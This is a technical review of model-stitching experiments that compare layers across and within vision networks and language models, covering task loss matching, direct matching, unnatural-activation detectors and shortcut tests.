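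To test how much the Swin blocks contribute, one could replace them with a linear classifier and retrain the adapter. If accuracy barely changed, the blocks were contributing little. The usual control with an untrained sender would test how much the sender's training contributes.

Mai and colleagues' control stitches a single model to itself at the same depth, so it skips no layers and would miss part of the problem here. A closer control would use the same kind of adapter to join block 3 of the ResNet-50 to a late position in the same ResNet-50, so differences between networks couldn't affect the result. If this join needed as powerful an adapter as the join to Swin-Tiny, the difficulty would come mainly from the skipped processing and would be little evidence about whether the two networks represent images differently.

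## Does the stitch supply the activations that the receiving layers expect?

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that networks stitched between distant layers gave the right answers without reproducing the activations the receiving network normally computes, but their error measurements were inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity tested the idea more directly by training a separate network for each receiver layer to recognize that layer's normal activations, then applying it to the activations the stitch supplied. When the stitch connected distant layers, its activations were usually easy to tell from normal ones, even when the stitched network was almost as accurate as the receiver.

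### Stitching networks to themselves

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s, which have eight residual blocks each, and ten ViT-Tis, which are small vision transformers with twelve blocks each, to classify CIFAR-10 images. Networks with the same architecture differed only in their random initialization. On average, the ResNets classified 93.57% of test images correctly and the transformers 88.86%.

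They stitched every block to every block, between networks of the same architecture and within each network, which is called self-stitching. Joining a network's layer 6 to the point after its own layer 2 makes it run layers 3 to 6 twice, while joining layer 2 to the point after layer 6 skips those layers. Joining a layer to itself only inserts the stitch, which can leave the network unchanged by passing its input straight through.

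Self-stitching is a useful control because the sender and receiver have the same weights. A low score can't come from a difference between networks, so it must come from the gap in depth or from the stitch.

Every task loss stitch started from the direct matching solution and then trained for 30 epochs. When a layer is stitched to itself, that solution is the identity map, so training starts from an exact copy of the original network.

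Each architecture has ten networks to stitch to themselves and 45 pairs of different networks. With 64 layer pairs for ResNet-18, 144 for ViT-Ti and two training methods, that makes 55 × (64 + 144) × 2 = 22,880 stitches. Balogh and Jelasity report the same number, so they apparently stitched each pair of networks in one direction only.

### Which layer scores highest

For each sender layer, Balogh and Jelasity found the receiver layer with the highest score and counted how often the two layers had the same number. This is the 2019 layer identification test, which they extended to layers within a single network.

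Direct matching gives two scores, the accuracy of the stitched network and the distance that remains between the supplied and expected representations. The comparison also includes orthogonal Procrustes distance, the gap left after rotating or reflecting one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. The table gives the percentage of searches that led to the same-numbered layer.

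| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | ViT-Ti, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.50 | 8.33 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 18.33 |
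| Random guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Between ResNets, the same-numbered layer nearly always scores best under linear CKA and the direct matching distance, so the diagonal returns. Under task loss matching, it scores best only about a third of the time. Under PWCCA, the rates are exactly 1 in 8 and 1 in 12, which is what would happen if the same receiver layer scored best for every sender layer.

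The 92.50% is much better than the 45.4% that Kornblith and colleagues got with linear regression, a method similar to direct matching. They used a different network, and a stitch is a more restricted regression because it applies one small map at every position. Either difference could explain the gap.

No measure reliably finds the same-numbered layer between vision transformers. CKA finds it about four times as often as guessing would, and task loss matching hardly beats guessing. One likely reason is that neighbouring layers are so similar. The test also counts a miss by one layer the same as a miss by ten. The low percentages are therefore evidence against each layer having one clear partner, but they don't rule out each layer matching several layers at similar depths. The result may not hold for transformers in general, since linear CKA identified 73.6% of sublayers in the 2019 transformer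 translation models.

The 100% scores within a single network are unsurprising, because a layer's distance from itself is zero. But even there, task loss matching failed for 29 of the 80 ResNet layers and 91 of the 120 transformer layers, where some other layer scored higher than the layer itself.

### The triangle inside one network

Balogh and Jelasity give the full self-stitching results for one ResNet-18. Each entry is the stitched network's accuracy after task loss matching, as a percentage of the original network's accuracy.

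| Sender layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 86 | 74 | 62 | 49 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 84 | 70 | 57 | 45 |
| 3 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 74 | 63 |
| 4 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| 5 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 88 |
| 6 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| 7 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
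| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scores form the same triangle as before. Every score on or below the diagonal is at least 97%. Above it, the scores fall gradually to 40%, where layer 1 replaces layer 8. Guessing would score about 11%. The sender and receiver are the same network, so the triangle doesn't depend on differences between separately trained networks.

The matrix also makes the failed identifications look less serious. Every layer scores 100% with itself, and layer 8 scores 100% in all eight positions, so if another layer beats the layer itself in this network, the difference is less than one percentage point. Balogh and Jelasity call identifying a layer as its own best match a bare minimum for any definition of similarity. But a stitched network can hardly be more accurate than the intact one, so once several layers reach that accuracy, small chance differences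 in training decide which comes first. The main problem is that task loss matching doesn't separate a layer from several others by a clear margin.

### Recognizing unnatural activations

To find out what the stitches were supplying, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiver layer. The detector is a full ResNet-18 or ViT-Ti, modified to take that layer's activations instead of an image. It first learns to classify CIFAR-10 images from the receiver's activations. They then fine-tune it on activations from both CIFAR-like images and a large set of unrelated images, so that it can separate the two by their energy:

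$$E(h) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{10} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the set of activations for one image, and $z_c(h)$ is the detector's score for class $c$. Energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. The fine-tuning penalizes energies above −25 for the CIFAR-like images and below −7 for the unrelated ones.

The researchers then compared the energies of the expected and supplied representations on CIFAR-10 test images. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen supplied representation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen expected one. A value of 50% means energy doesn't separate the two groups at all, and 100% means it separates them perfectly. For example, if three expected representations had energies of −26, −25 and −24, and three supplied ones had −25.5, −20 and −10, the supplied energy would be higher in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUROC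 would be 7/9, or about 78%.

These are the AUROC values for the same self-stitched ResNet-18, as percentages:

| Sender layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 53 | 52 | 65 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| 3 | 100 | 59 | 65 | 64 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 79 | 55 | 84 | 93 | 100 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 95 | 75 | 51 | 60 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
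| 6 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 65 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 89 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 91 | 29 | 88 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 86 | 10 | 70 |

When layer 8 replaces layer 1, the stitched network keeps essentially all of its accuracy, but the detector perfectly distinguishes the supplied activations from normal ones. The detector's AUROC is at least 90% for 18 of the 28 joins that put a later layer in an earlier position. Joins that put an earlier layer in a much later position also supply unnatural activations, but they reduce accuracy too.

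Some backward joins produce activations that look natural. Replacing layer 4 with layer 5 gives a relative accuracy of 99% and an AUROC of 51%, and replacing layer 1 with layer 2 gives 100% and 53%. So unnatural activations can't explain every high score off the diagonal, and some neighbouring layers seem to be interchangeable.

Even a layer stitched to itself can receive unnatural activations. For layer 6, the AUROC is 89%, although the stitch started as the identity map and didn't need to change. Balogh and Jelasity found the same problem between corresponding layers of separately trained networks, often in the transformers and towards the end of the ResNets. Only the early layers of the ResNets were consistently free of it.

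The AUROCs of 29% and 10% in the column for layer 7 are well below 50%, which means that the supplied activations are unusual in the opposite way. They tend to have *lower* energy than the normal ones, so the detector classifies them more confidently. Layer 8 probably separates the classes more cleanly than layer 7, so a stitch from layer 8 could give the layer after layer 7 unusually clear examples of each class.

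### Checking the detector

Resizing the activation grid seemed a possible cause of the unnatural activations, because in the column for layer 1 the AUROC jumps from 53% to 100% between sender layers 2 and 3, exactly where the grid changes size. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout. Its distant layers still stitched well under task loss matching, and the supplied activations remained unnatural. The results for the vision transformers, which never change the number of tokens between blocks, are consistent with this.

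The detector learned what abnormal activations look like from unrelated images, not from stitched networks, so it could miss abnormalities that only stitches produce. An AUROC of 100% also doesn't measure how abnormal the activations are, because a small shift in energy gives the same value as a large one if the two groups no longer overlap.

More importantly, an activation can look natural without being the expected one for a given image. In the earlier two-bit example, the stitch sent (1, 0) to the receiver for two different inputs. (1, 0) is a normal activation, but it is wrong for half of the inputs with that label.

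Csiszárik and colleagues had already found signs of this freedom by comparing the supplied and expected representations at equal depth. They initialized a stitch at layer 3 of a ten-layer network with the direct matching solution, then trained it on task loss. The loss improved while the fit to the expected activations got worse. Separately, they stitched a ResNet to itself and penalized high CKA between the supplied and expected representations. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. A receiver can therefore work well with activations that differ considerably from its usual ones, even when the usual ones are available without translation.

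### What direct matching changes

Direct matching doesn't use the labels, so it can't select activations just because they produce the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity used 100 training images for each fit, and every position on the grid counts as an example. Early ResNet layers have 32 × 32 positions, so 100 images give 102,400 examples for fitting 65 numbers per output channel. In the last stage, there are 1,600 examples for fitting 513 numbers per output channel.

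With direct matching, Balogh and Jelasity got high accuracy only when the detector classified the supplied activations as natural. So unnatural activations aren't enough for a high score, and the stitch also needs training on labels to find ones that the receiver classifies correctly.

Resizing may matter more for direct matching. In the ResNet with a constant grid, direct matching reached high accuracy with natural activations, which suggests that some of its low scores in ordinary ResNets come from detail lost when the grid shrinks.

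Balogh and Jelasity also ran two tests that Frances Ding and colleagues proposed in 2021. Both tests take the representation with the highest linear probe accuracy as a reference, then check whether representations with lower probe accuracy are also further from it according to the measure being tested. The score is the rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 1 if they agree perfectly.

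The sensitivity test uses copies of one layer with more and more of its low-variance directions removed, and a good measure should detect the removal. The specificity test uses all the layers of many copies of one architecture, and a good measure should be unaffected by differences that come only from random initialization. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across six settings, which pair each of the two architectures with CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers).

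| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, accuracy | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, distance | 0.75 to 0.91 | about 0 to 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | about 0 to 0.99 |

Direct matching accuracy is the most consistent of these measures. Direct matching distance identified ResNet layers very well on CIFAR-10, but it had no significant correlation in the specificity test for ResNets on ImageNet, so its success may not carry over to harder tasks.

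These tests can't establish one-to-one correspondence, because they compare every representation with a single reference. For transformers on CIFAR-10, direct matching accuracy had a specificity correlation of 0.92 but identified the same-numbered layer in only 11.85% of searches. A measure can therefore rank layers correctly by their distance from the best one and still fail to match individual layers.

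Balogh and Jelasity also report very low direct matching similarities for late layers on ImageNet, even within a single network and especially in the transformers. They suggest that the task may be too hard for such small models, which would make their representations brittle, or that the late activations vary in too few directions for the fit to work well. Either way, a low direct matching score doesn't necessarily mean that two layers do different things.

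### Why an earlier attempt failed

Hernandez and colleagues had also trained stitches to match the expected activations, and got low accuracy throughout. Balogh and Jelasity later found that direct matching does badly between most distant layers too, but it often succeeded between corresponding and neighbouring layers.

The fitting method is one possible reason. Hernandez and colleagues minimized the squared error by gradient descent for thirty epochs, while Balogh and Jelasity calculated the solution directly. With an affine stitch, the squared error has no poor local minima, but gradient descent can be very slow along directions in which the activations vary little. If it stops early, the stitch will have learned the large variations and missed small ones that the receiver needs.

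The training settings could have made this worse. Hernandez and colleagues chose settings that worked for training the ResNets, including a fairly strong weight decay, which constantly pulls a stitch's weights towards zero. When the squared error is small, weight decay can outweigh it and keep the stitch from reaching the best fit. A calculated solution avoids both problems.

The stitch's starting values also matter, at least for task loss matching. Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitches trained from random values sometimes got stuck at low accuracy, while those that started from the least-squares fit did consistently well.

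Still, an exact fit can fail even at equal depth. In Csiszárik and colleagues' comparison, direct matching worked fairly well at almost every layer of the ten-layer network and in part of the ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other cuts. This is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' explanation that the stitch is fitted without information about which directions matter for the task.

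Errors can also grow after the stitch. Mai and colleagues trained stitches between large 24-layer vision transformers to match the expected activations. The error was tiny at the stitch but much larger at the receiver's output, especially when the stitch came early and many frozen layers followed it. Training the stitches to match the receiver's final features instead gave better results, yet left the error at the stitch about as low as before. Two stitches can therefore fit the expected representation about equally well and still lead to quite different outputs.

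Athanasiadis and colleagues combine the two approaches by fitting the stitch to the expected activations both at its own output and at every later layer up to the one before the classifier. This trains the stitch to reproduce what the later layers use and makes it less likely to reach the answer through unusual activations. In their experiments, this method usually gave higher similarity than direct matching.

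### What unnatural activations do and don't prove

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures of task loss matching to unnatural activations. The evidence for this is good for distant layers, where the activations are abnormal, high accuracy depends on training with labels, and direct matching gives low scores for many of the same pairs. But this evidence doesn't prove that the two layers lack shared information, or even that the receiver is working in an unusual way.

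Researchers who edit a network's activations to study how it works face the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common editing methods produce activations outside the normal range. Even very mild edits can have this effect. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a circle of radius $r$, and an edit combines the horizontal coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the vertical coordinate of $(0, r)$. The result, $(r, r)$, is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle, even though each coordinate came from a normal activation.

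Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on the computation of interest. If $\psi$ is everything the network does after the edit, a change $v$ is harmless for the set of activations $X$ when

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

They call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use, which can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. A departure that doesn't change the output doesn't matter if the claim is only that a sender's layer can replace a receiver's layer, but it might matter a great deal if the claim is that the receiver then computes its answer in the usual way.

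The detector can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the activations at the stitch. Checking later layers would help, since if the activations there returned to normal, the departure at the stitch would probably be harmless. But this test could be too strict for a residual network, where shortcuts can carry a change forward even if it doesn't affect any block's output.

One could also test whether the stitch needs unnatural activations by training it on task loss with a penalty for activations outside the normal range. If accuracy stayed high, the unnatural activations would be a side effect of training without the penalty, whereas a collapse would mean the result depends on them. Grant and colleagues used a similar penalty for edits in a language model with 7 billion parameters. It brought the edited activations closer to normal ones without changing accuracy on the target behaviour.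 Those edits therefore didn't need the unnatural part, though stitches between distant layers might.

Failure under task loss matching is easier to interpret, and Balogh and Jelasity still accept it as evidence that two layers are functionally different. Training could use any activations the stitch was able to produce, including ones the receiving layers don't normally get, and they still couldn't perform the task. This conclusion applies only to the kind of stitch used, because an affine stitch can't replace the processing done by skipped layers.

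A stitch's failure must also persist under better training before it counts as evidence that two networks are incompatible. When Mai and colleagues joined two large vision transformers after layer 2 and trained a nonlinear stitch on task loss from a random start, it reached only 25.1% accuracy on a difficult image dataset. A stitch of the same design reached 51.7% when it was first trained to match the receiver's final features and then trained on task loss. Testing only the random start would have badly underestimated how well the two networks fit together.

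## Does successful stitching show that two layers hold the same information?

Matching layers by stitching relies on the inference that if one layer can replace another, the two hold similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this inference by stitching together networks they had built to use different information. They count two networks as similar only if both respond to the same patterns in the input. If one network recognizes birds by shape and another by plumage, they are different, even if they assign the same labels. This distinction matters because networks often learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

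All their stitches join layers at the same depth, so the experiments are about what a good score means and don't directly test the triangle pattern.

### Colours and digits

Smith and colleagues put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained ResNet-18s on different versions of the data. A digit network learned to classify the digit while the colours varied at random, so it had to use shape. A colour network learned to classify the colour while the digits varied at random. A third network was trained only on plain patches of colour, so it could learn nothing about digits.

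They then stitched each network into the digit network. They trained the stitch on images where every digit had its own colour, so either cue was enough to determine the label. The digit network alone was 97.8% accurate on such images. With the cut before the first block, stitching in either the colour network or the plain-patch network raised accuracy to 99.9%. The results were similar at the other four cuts.

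The colour network could have passed on information about shape even though it had never needed that information. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, which contain no digits. The stitched network still labelled 100% of the patches correctly at every cut. The receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%.

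A sender with random weights also scored 100% in this experiment. Colour is so easy to extract that a linear probe could read it perfectly from every layer of an untrained ResNet-18. Anyone who ran the usual control with an untrained sender would therefore have had reason not to read anything into the score. Smith and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because it shows that a stitch works whenever the classes are separate, whatever separated them. That seems right, but it also means these colour experiments are better evidence about the risks of easy tasks than about trained networks in general.

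The digit experiments also give reason to doubt that stitching shows which of two representations is better. Replacing the digit network's early layers with those of the plain-patch network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. The opposite replacement raised the plain-patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. If these gains meant that the replacement layers were better, each network's early layers would have to be better than the other's.

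### Birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s on harder data. One network learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, which tend to make networks rely on texture. Another learned from Stylized ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the object, so the network has to use shape. A third recognized ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

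They also tested stitching without a sender. For each class, they picked a random point in the receiver's activation space and scattered examples around it, then trained a stitch to pass this clustered noise to the receiver. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses for each cut.

| Sender to receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
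| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) to birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Each cut comes just before the named part of the receiver. The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

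In the birdsong result, the stitched network beats the receiver only at the last cut, where just a linear classifier remains of the birdsong network. The 88.4% therefore shows only that the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph, as expected. The failure in the second row is also less clear than it looks, because the Stylized network gets only 56.2% on its own images and was very unlikely to reach 76.1% through a stitch.

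The noise result is harder to dismiss. With the cut before block 3, several frozen blocks of an image classifier correctly sorted a thousand kinds of random noise. This also addresses the doubt, raised by the CIFAR-10 experiments, that a stitch might work for ten classes but not many more. The stitch worked with a thousand classes from block 3 onwards, although it failed at the two earliest cuts.

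### Why separate clusters are enough

The stitch only has to move each group to a place where the receiver will label it correctly, regardless of why the sender grouped its inputs that way, as in the earlier example with one photograph per class. Smith and colleagues describe the stitch and the receiver's remaining layers as a complex but fixed probe.

The noise clusters are extremely easy to separate. Before block 2 of their ResNet-18, the activations for one image are 64 grids of 7 × 7, or 3,136 numbers. Each cluster's centre has random values between 0 and 1, so two centres are typically about $\sqrt{3136/6} \approx 23$ apart. Along the line between them, examples scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so an example would have to be more than 100 standard deviations from its own centre to cross the midpoint.

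Smith and colleagues tested the explanation by increasing the scatter, with the cut before block 3 of a digit classifier. Accuracy fell from 99.7% with a scatter of 0.5 to 96.0% at 1.0. They attribute the drop to the clusters becoming less separable, but in so many dimensions, the clusters would still hardly overlap at 1.0. More likely, accuracy fell because the stitch, which applies the same small map at every position, and the frozen receiver couldn't make full use of the separation.

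Another experiment stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted every label by one, so that an image of a 0 had to be classified as a 1. The stitched network worked well at later cuts but lost some accuracy at early ones. The sender and receiver are the same layer, so they certainly hold the same information. But the stitch did not preserve the meaning of that information, because it turned the activations for one digit into activations that the receiver classifies as another digit.

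Simplifying the stitch doesn't necessarily make stitching a better test of whether two layers hold the same information. When Smith and colleagues penalized large weights in the stitch between a colour network and a digit network, it still reached at least 99.9% accuracy. Stronger penalties made it fail at some cuts, but they also made the stitch from the colour network to itself fail.

In all the successful cases, the sender's activations contained the label. The noise clusters contain it perfectly because each class has its own cluster. The results therefore don't conflict with Almudévar and Ortega, whose account of stitching concerns only information about the label, but they refute the stronger claim that a successful stitch shows that two layers hold the same information about the image.

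### Matching the receiver's later layers too

Athanasiadis and colleagues have proposed two ways to make stitching stricter. One is the method described earlier that fits the stitch to the receiver's later layers as well. They introduced it as functional latent alignment in the first version of their paper, in May 2025. Let $h_l(x)$ be the receiver's own activations at layer $l$, and let $\tilde h_l(x)$ be the activations there in the stitched network. If the receiver has $k$ layers and the stitch enters after layer $j$, the objective is

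$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\, \frac{\lVert \tilde h_l(x) - h_l(x)\rVert_F}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_F}\right].$$

The objective uses no labels. Its weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of $h_l(x)$ prevents layers with large activations from dominating. Keeping only the first term, $l=j$, gives direct matching.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the methods using adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. They used these examples to train a stitch between ordinary classifiers that had no resistance to them. With task loss matching, the stitched network could score well on adversarial examples, although neither original network could. With direct matching or functional latent alignment, the stitched network had some resistance only if at least one of the original networks did. This is good evidence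 that a stitch trained on task loss can create an ability that neither network had.

Another experiment tested for shortcuts by adding a small marker to each training image that revealed its class. Neither network had seen the markers before. Stitches trained on task loss learned to use them and did worse on clean images. Stitches trained with functional latent alignment or direct matching kept their accuracy on clean images. But when the sender was trained on ImageNet and the receiver on CIFAR-10, these two methods also produced stitches at deeper layers that used markers whose location revealed the class.

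### Images the sender can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues added a test called invariance-aware stitching in the revised paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The test checks whether the receiver ignores the same differences between images as the sender.

Each training image $x$ is replaced by a substitute $x'$, which starts as random noise and is adjusted over 200 steps until the sender's layer gives it almost the same activations as $x$. The substitute can look nothing like $x$. The stitch is trained on these substitutes, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target, and then tested on real images.

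Suppose the sender uses only colour and the receiver uses only shape. For a 7 on a green background, $x'$ might be a green blur. The blur has no 7 for the receiver to detect, so the stitch learns to map the sender's activations for green to the receiver's activations for a blur. The real image produces the same sender activations, so the stitch outputs the same blur activations and the stitched network disagrees with the receiver. If both the sender and the receiver used shape, $x'$ would have to preserve the shape, and the stitched network would agree with the receiver.

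The stitch's training target has to come from the receiver. If the stitch is trained on correct labels instead, replacing $x$ with $x'$ changes very little, because the sender's activations don't distinguish the two inputs and both have the same label.

Athanasiadis and colleagues scored how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's. Between networks trained to rely on different cues, agreement dropped much more sharply with this test than with ordinary stitching. Ordinary direct matching had detected some of the differences, but its similarity scores were usually high again in the deepest layers. When stitches were trained with direct matching or functional latent alignment, the test also largely stopped them from using markers that neither network had seen before, but stitches trained on the receiver's output could still use them to some extent.

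The method depends on how good the substitute images are. The images kept their class well on CIFAR-10, but drifted from it noticeably at some layers on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With a larger vision transformer and the receiver's output as the target, the test failed even when the researchers stitched a network to itself, where the right stitch is trivial. Low agreement in that setting therefore isn't evidence that two layers differ.

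### The triangle without labels

The 2025 version also includes a cross-layer experiment. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched each of nine positions in one network to each of nine in another, making 81 joins per pair of networks. They used a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-18 without its shortcuts.

Functional latent alignment produced the same asymmetry as task loss matching. Direct matching was less one-sided, though near the diagonal it also favoured joins from later to earlier layers. For example, layer 5 replaced layer 3 better than layer 3 replaced layer 5. This advantage disappeared as the joins approached those from the latest sender layers to the earliest receiver positions. As the researchers added later layers to the objective one at a time, the matrix changed smoothly from the direct matching pattern to the triangular one.

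The asymmetry can't come only from training on labels, because functional latent alignment doesn't use labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that late layers still hold information that early receiver positions can use, if the stitch gets guidance from the layers further on. They also found the asymmetry in the network without shortcuts, so it isn't limited to residual networks.

This makes it less likely that the high scores all result from cheating, but doesn't rule that out. The matrix shows accuracy, not how closely the stitched network reproduced the receiver's activations. In the deepest layers, images of the same class already have similar activations, so a stitch could nearly match those activations by passing on little more than the class.

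Averaging the results of stitching in both directions makes each layer match itself best again. For example, in the ResNet-18 that Balogh and Jelasity stitched to itself, the two stitches between layers 1 and 8 average 70%, while each layer scores 100% with itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that this averaging correctly identified corresponding layers within a network and improved identification in their other comparisons.

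The cross-layer experiment didn't use the substitute images. Using them would probably lower the late-to-early scores under direct matching, since an early layer responds to many image differences that a late layer doesn't.

### What stitching is good for

Successful stitching still supports the weaker claim that a receiver can work with a sender's activations, which measures of geometry don't establish. Hernandez and colleagues defend stitching on the grounds that it starts from what similar representations should be able to do, and that accuracy scores are easy to interpret. *KLAS* (2026), which uses stitching to build networks that trade accuracy against computation, similarly notes that a sender can hold enough information for the receiver's task even if their geometries differ.

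Two layers can also represent situations similarly without stitching successfully. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares models that predict how a simulated environment will change. Two such models may place the same situations close together even if neither can plan from the other's activations, so the study stitches them to test planning directly. When both models were strong planners, stitching tended to work about equally well in both directions.

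The most practical results come from Mai and colleagues, who stitched large vision models trained on different data for different purposes. Their main pair was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images with text. Both have 24 layers, and every stitch joined a layer in one model to the same-numbered layer in the other. The table gives accuracy on a satellite image task with DINOv2 as the sender. In all three rows, the stitch is trained on task loss at the end, but it starts differently in each.

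| Starting point of the stitch | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Matching the receiver's final features | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

A stitch's initialization matters most in early layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal has to pass back through so many frozen layers that it trains a randomly initialized stitch poorly. Late stitches work better with every method. These experiments used a nonlinear stitch, but a linear one did nearly as well from layer 6 on.

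Mai and colleagues report 18 classification results across three datasets. In 16 of them, the stitched pair outperformed both models in the control described earlier, where each model has the same stitch inserted on its own. In the other two, the pair fell short by half a point or less. Gains like these are evidence that the layers do *not* hold the same information, because stitching would not improve results if the sender's layers supplied only what the receiver's own layers would have.

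The gains also don't seem to depend on a stitch adapted to one set of labels. Mai and colleagues trained a stitch at layer 22 to match final features on 1.1 million general images, then fitted only a linear classifier to the satellite task. Accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitch trained on the satellite images.

Failed stitches can also be informative, although Smith and colleagues object that a failure might only mean that training missed a good stitch. Mai and colleagues could compare both directions, and found that CLIP, an older and weaker model, did poorly as a sender into stronger receivers but worked well as a receiver for stronger senders. Since the same training recipe worked in one direction, it is more plausible that CLIP's early layers had lost information that the receivers use than that training missed a good stitch.

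Stitching also saved computation in a language model that takes in images through both CLIP and DINOv2. Sharing the first 22 layers between the two vision models kept 45% of the benefit of having a second one, with 4.3% extra computation instead of 100%. Sharing 14 layers kept 84% of the benefit with 39% extra computation.

### What each result supports

The conclusions below assume that the stitch is affine or similarly weak, and that an untrained sender does badly in the same position.

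| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching works in one direction | The receiver can do this task from the sender's layer | Whether the layers respond to the same things in the input |
| Task loss matching works in both directions | Each layer has about as much usable information about the label as the other | Whether they use the same cues |
| Direct matching gives high accuracy | The sender's layer can supply the parts of the expected representation that the task needs | Whether the sender's layer holds more besides |
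| Functional latent alignment gives high accuracy | The join can work without training on labels | How closely the receiver's activations return to normal |
| Agreement stays high with images the sender can't tell apart | The receiver mostly ignores what the sender ignores | Whether the sender ignores what the receiver ignores |
| The stitched network beats both originals with the same stitch added | The two networks' layers contribute different useful things | What those things are |
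| The stitch fails, but the same method works in a comparable control | This kind of stitch can't make the layers interchangeable | Whether information is missing or only needs more processing |

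## Do layers match by relative depth, and does each match one layer or several?

When two networks differ in depth, their layers can't all match one to one. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so at least 48 of the Llama layers must either share a match with another Llama layer or have no match.

Researchers usually pair layers by relative depth. This is right if a deeper network does the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps. But it might instead do the same early work and then add something new, in which case layers would match by number, at least at the start. Language models are useful for testing this because companies release them in many depths.

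### Nearest neighbours in 24 language models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, and recorded the activations at the last token of each text after every block. For each layer and each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations.

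Two layers score high if they give the same texts as neighbours. Let $D$ be the set of texts, and let $U_k(x,f)$ be the $k$ texts whose activations at layer $f$ are closest to those of text $x$, by cosine distance. The overlap between layers $f$ and $g$ is

$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big|\,U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g)\,\big|.$$

With $k=10$, this score is the average share of the ten neighbours that the two layers have in common. Lists drawn at random would give about 10/2,047, or 0.005. Rotating the activations changes neither this overlap nor CKA. But each text contributes only its own short list, so a small group of extreme inputs can't dominate the overlap score as it can CKA.

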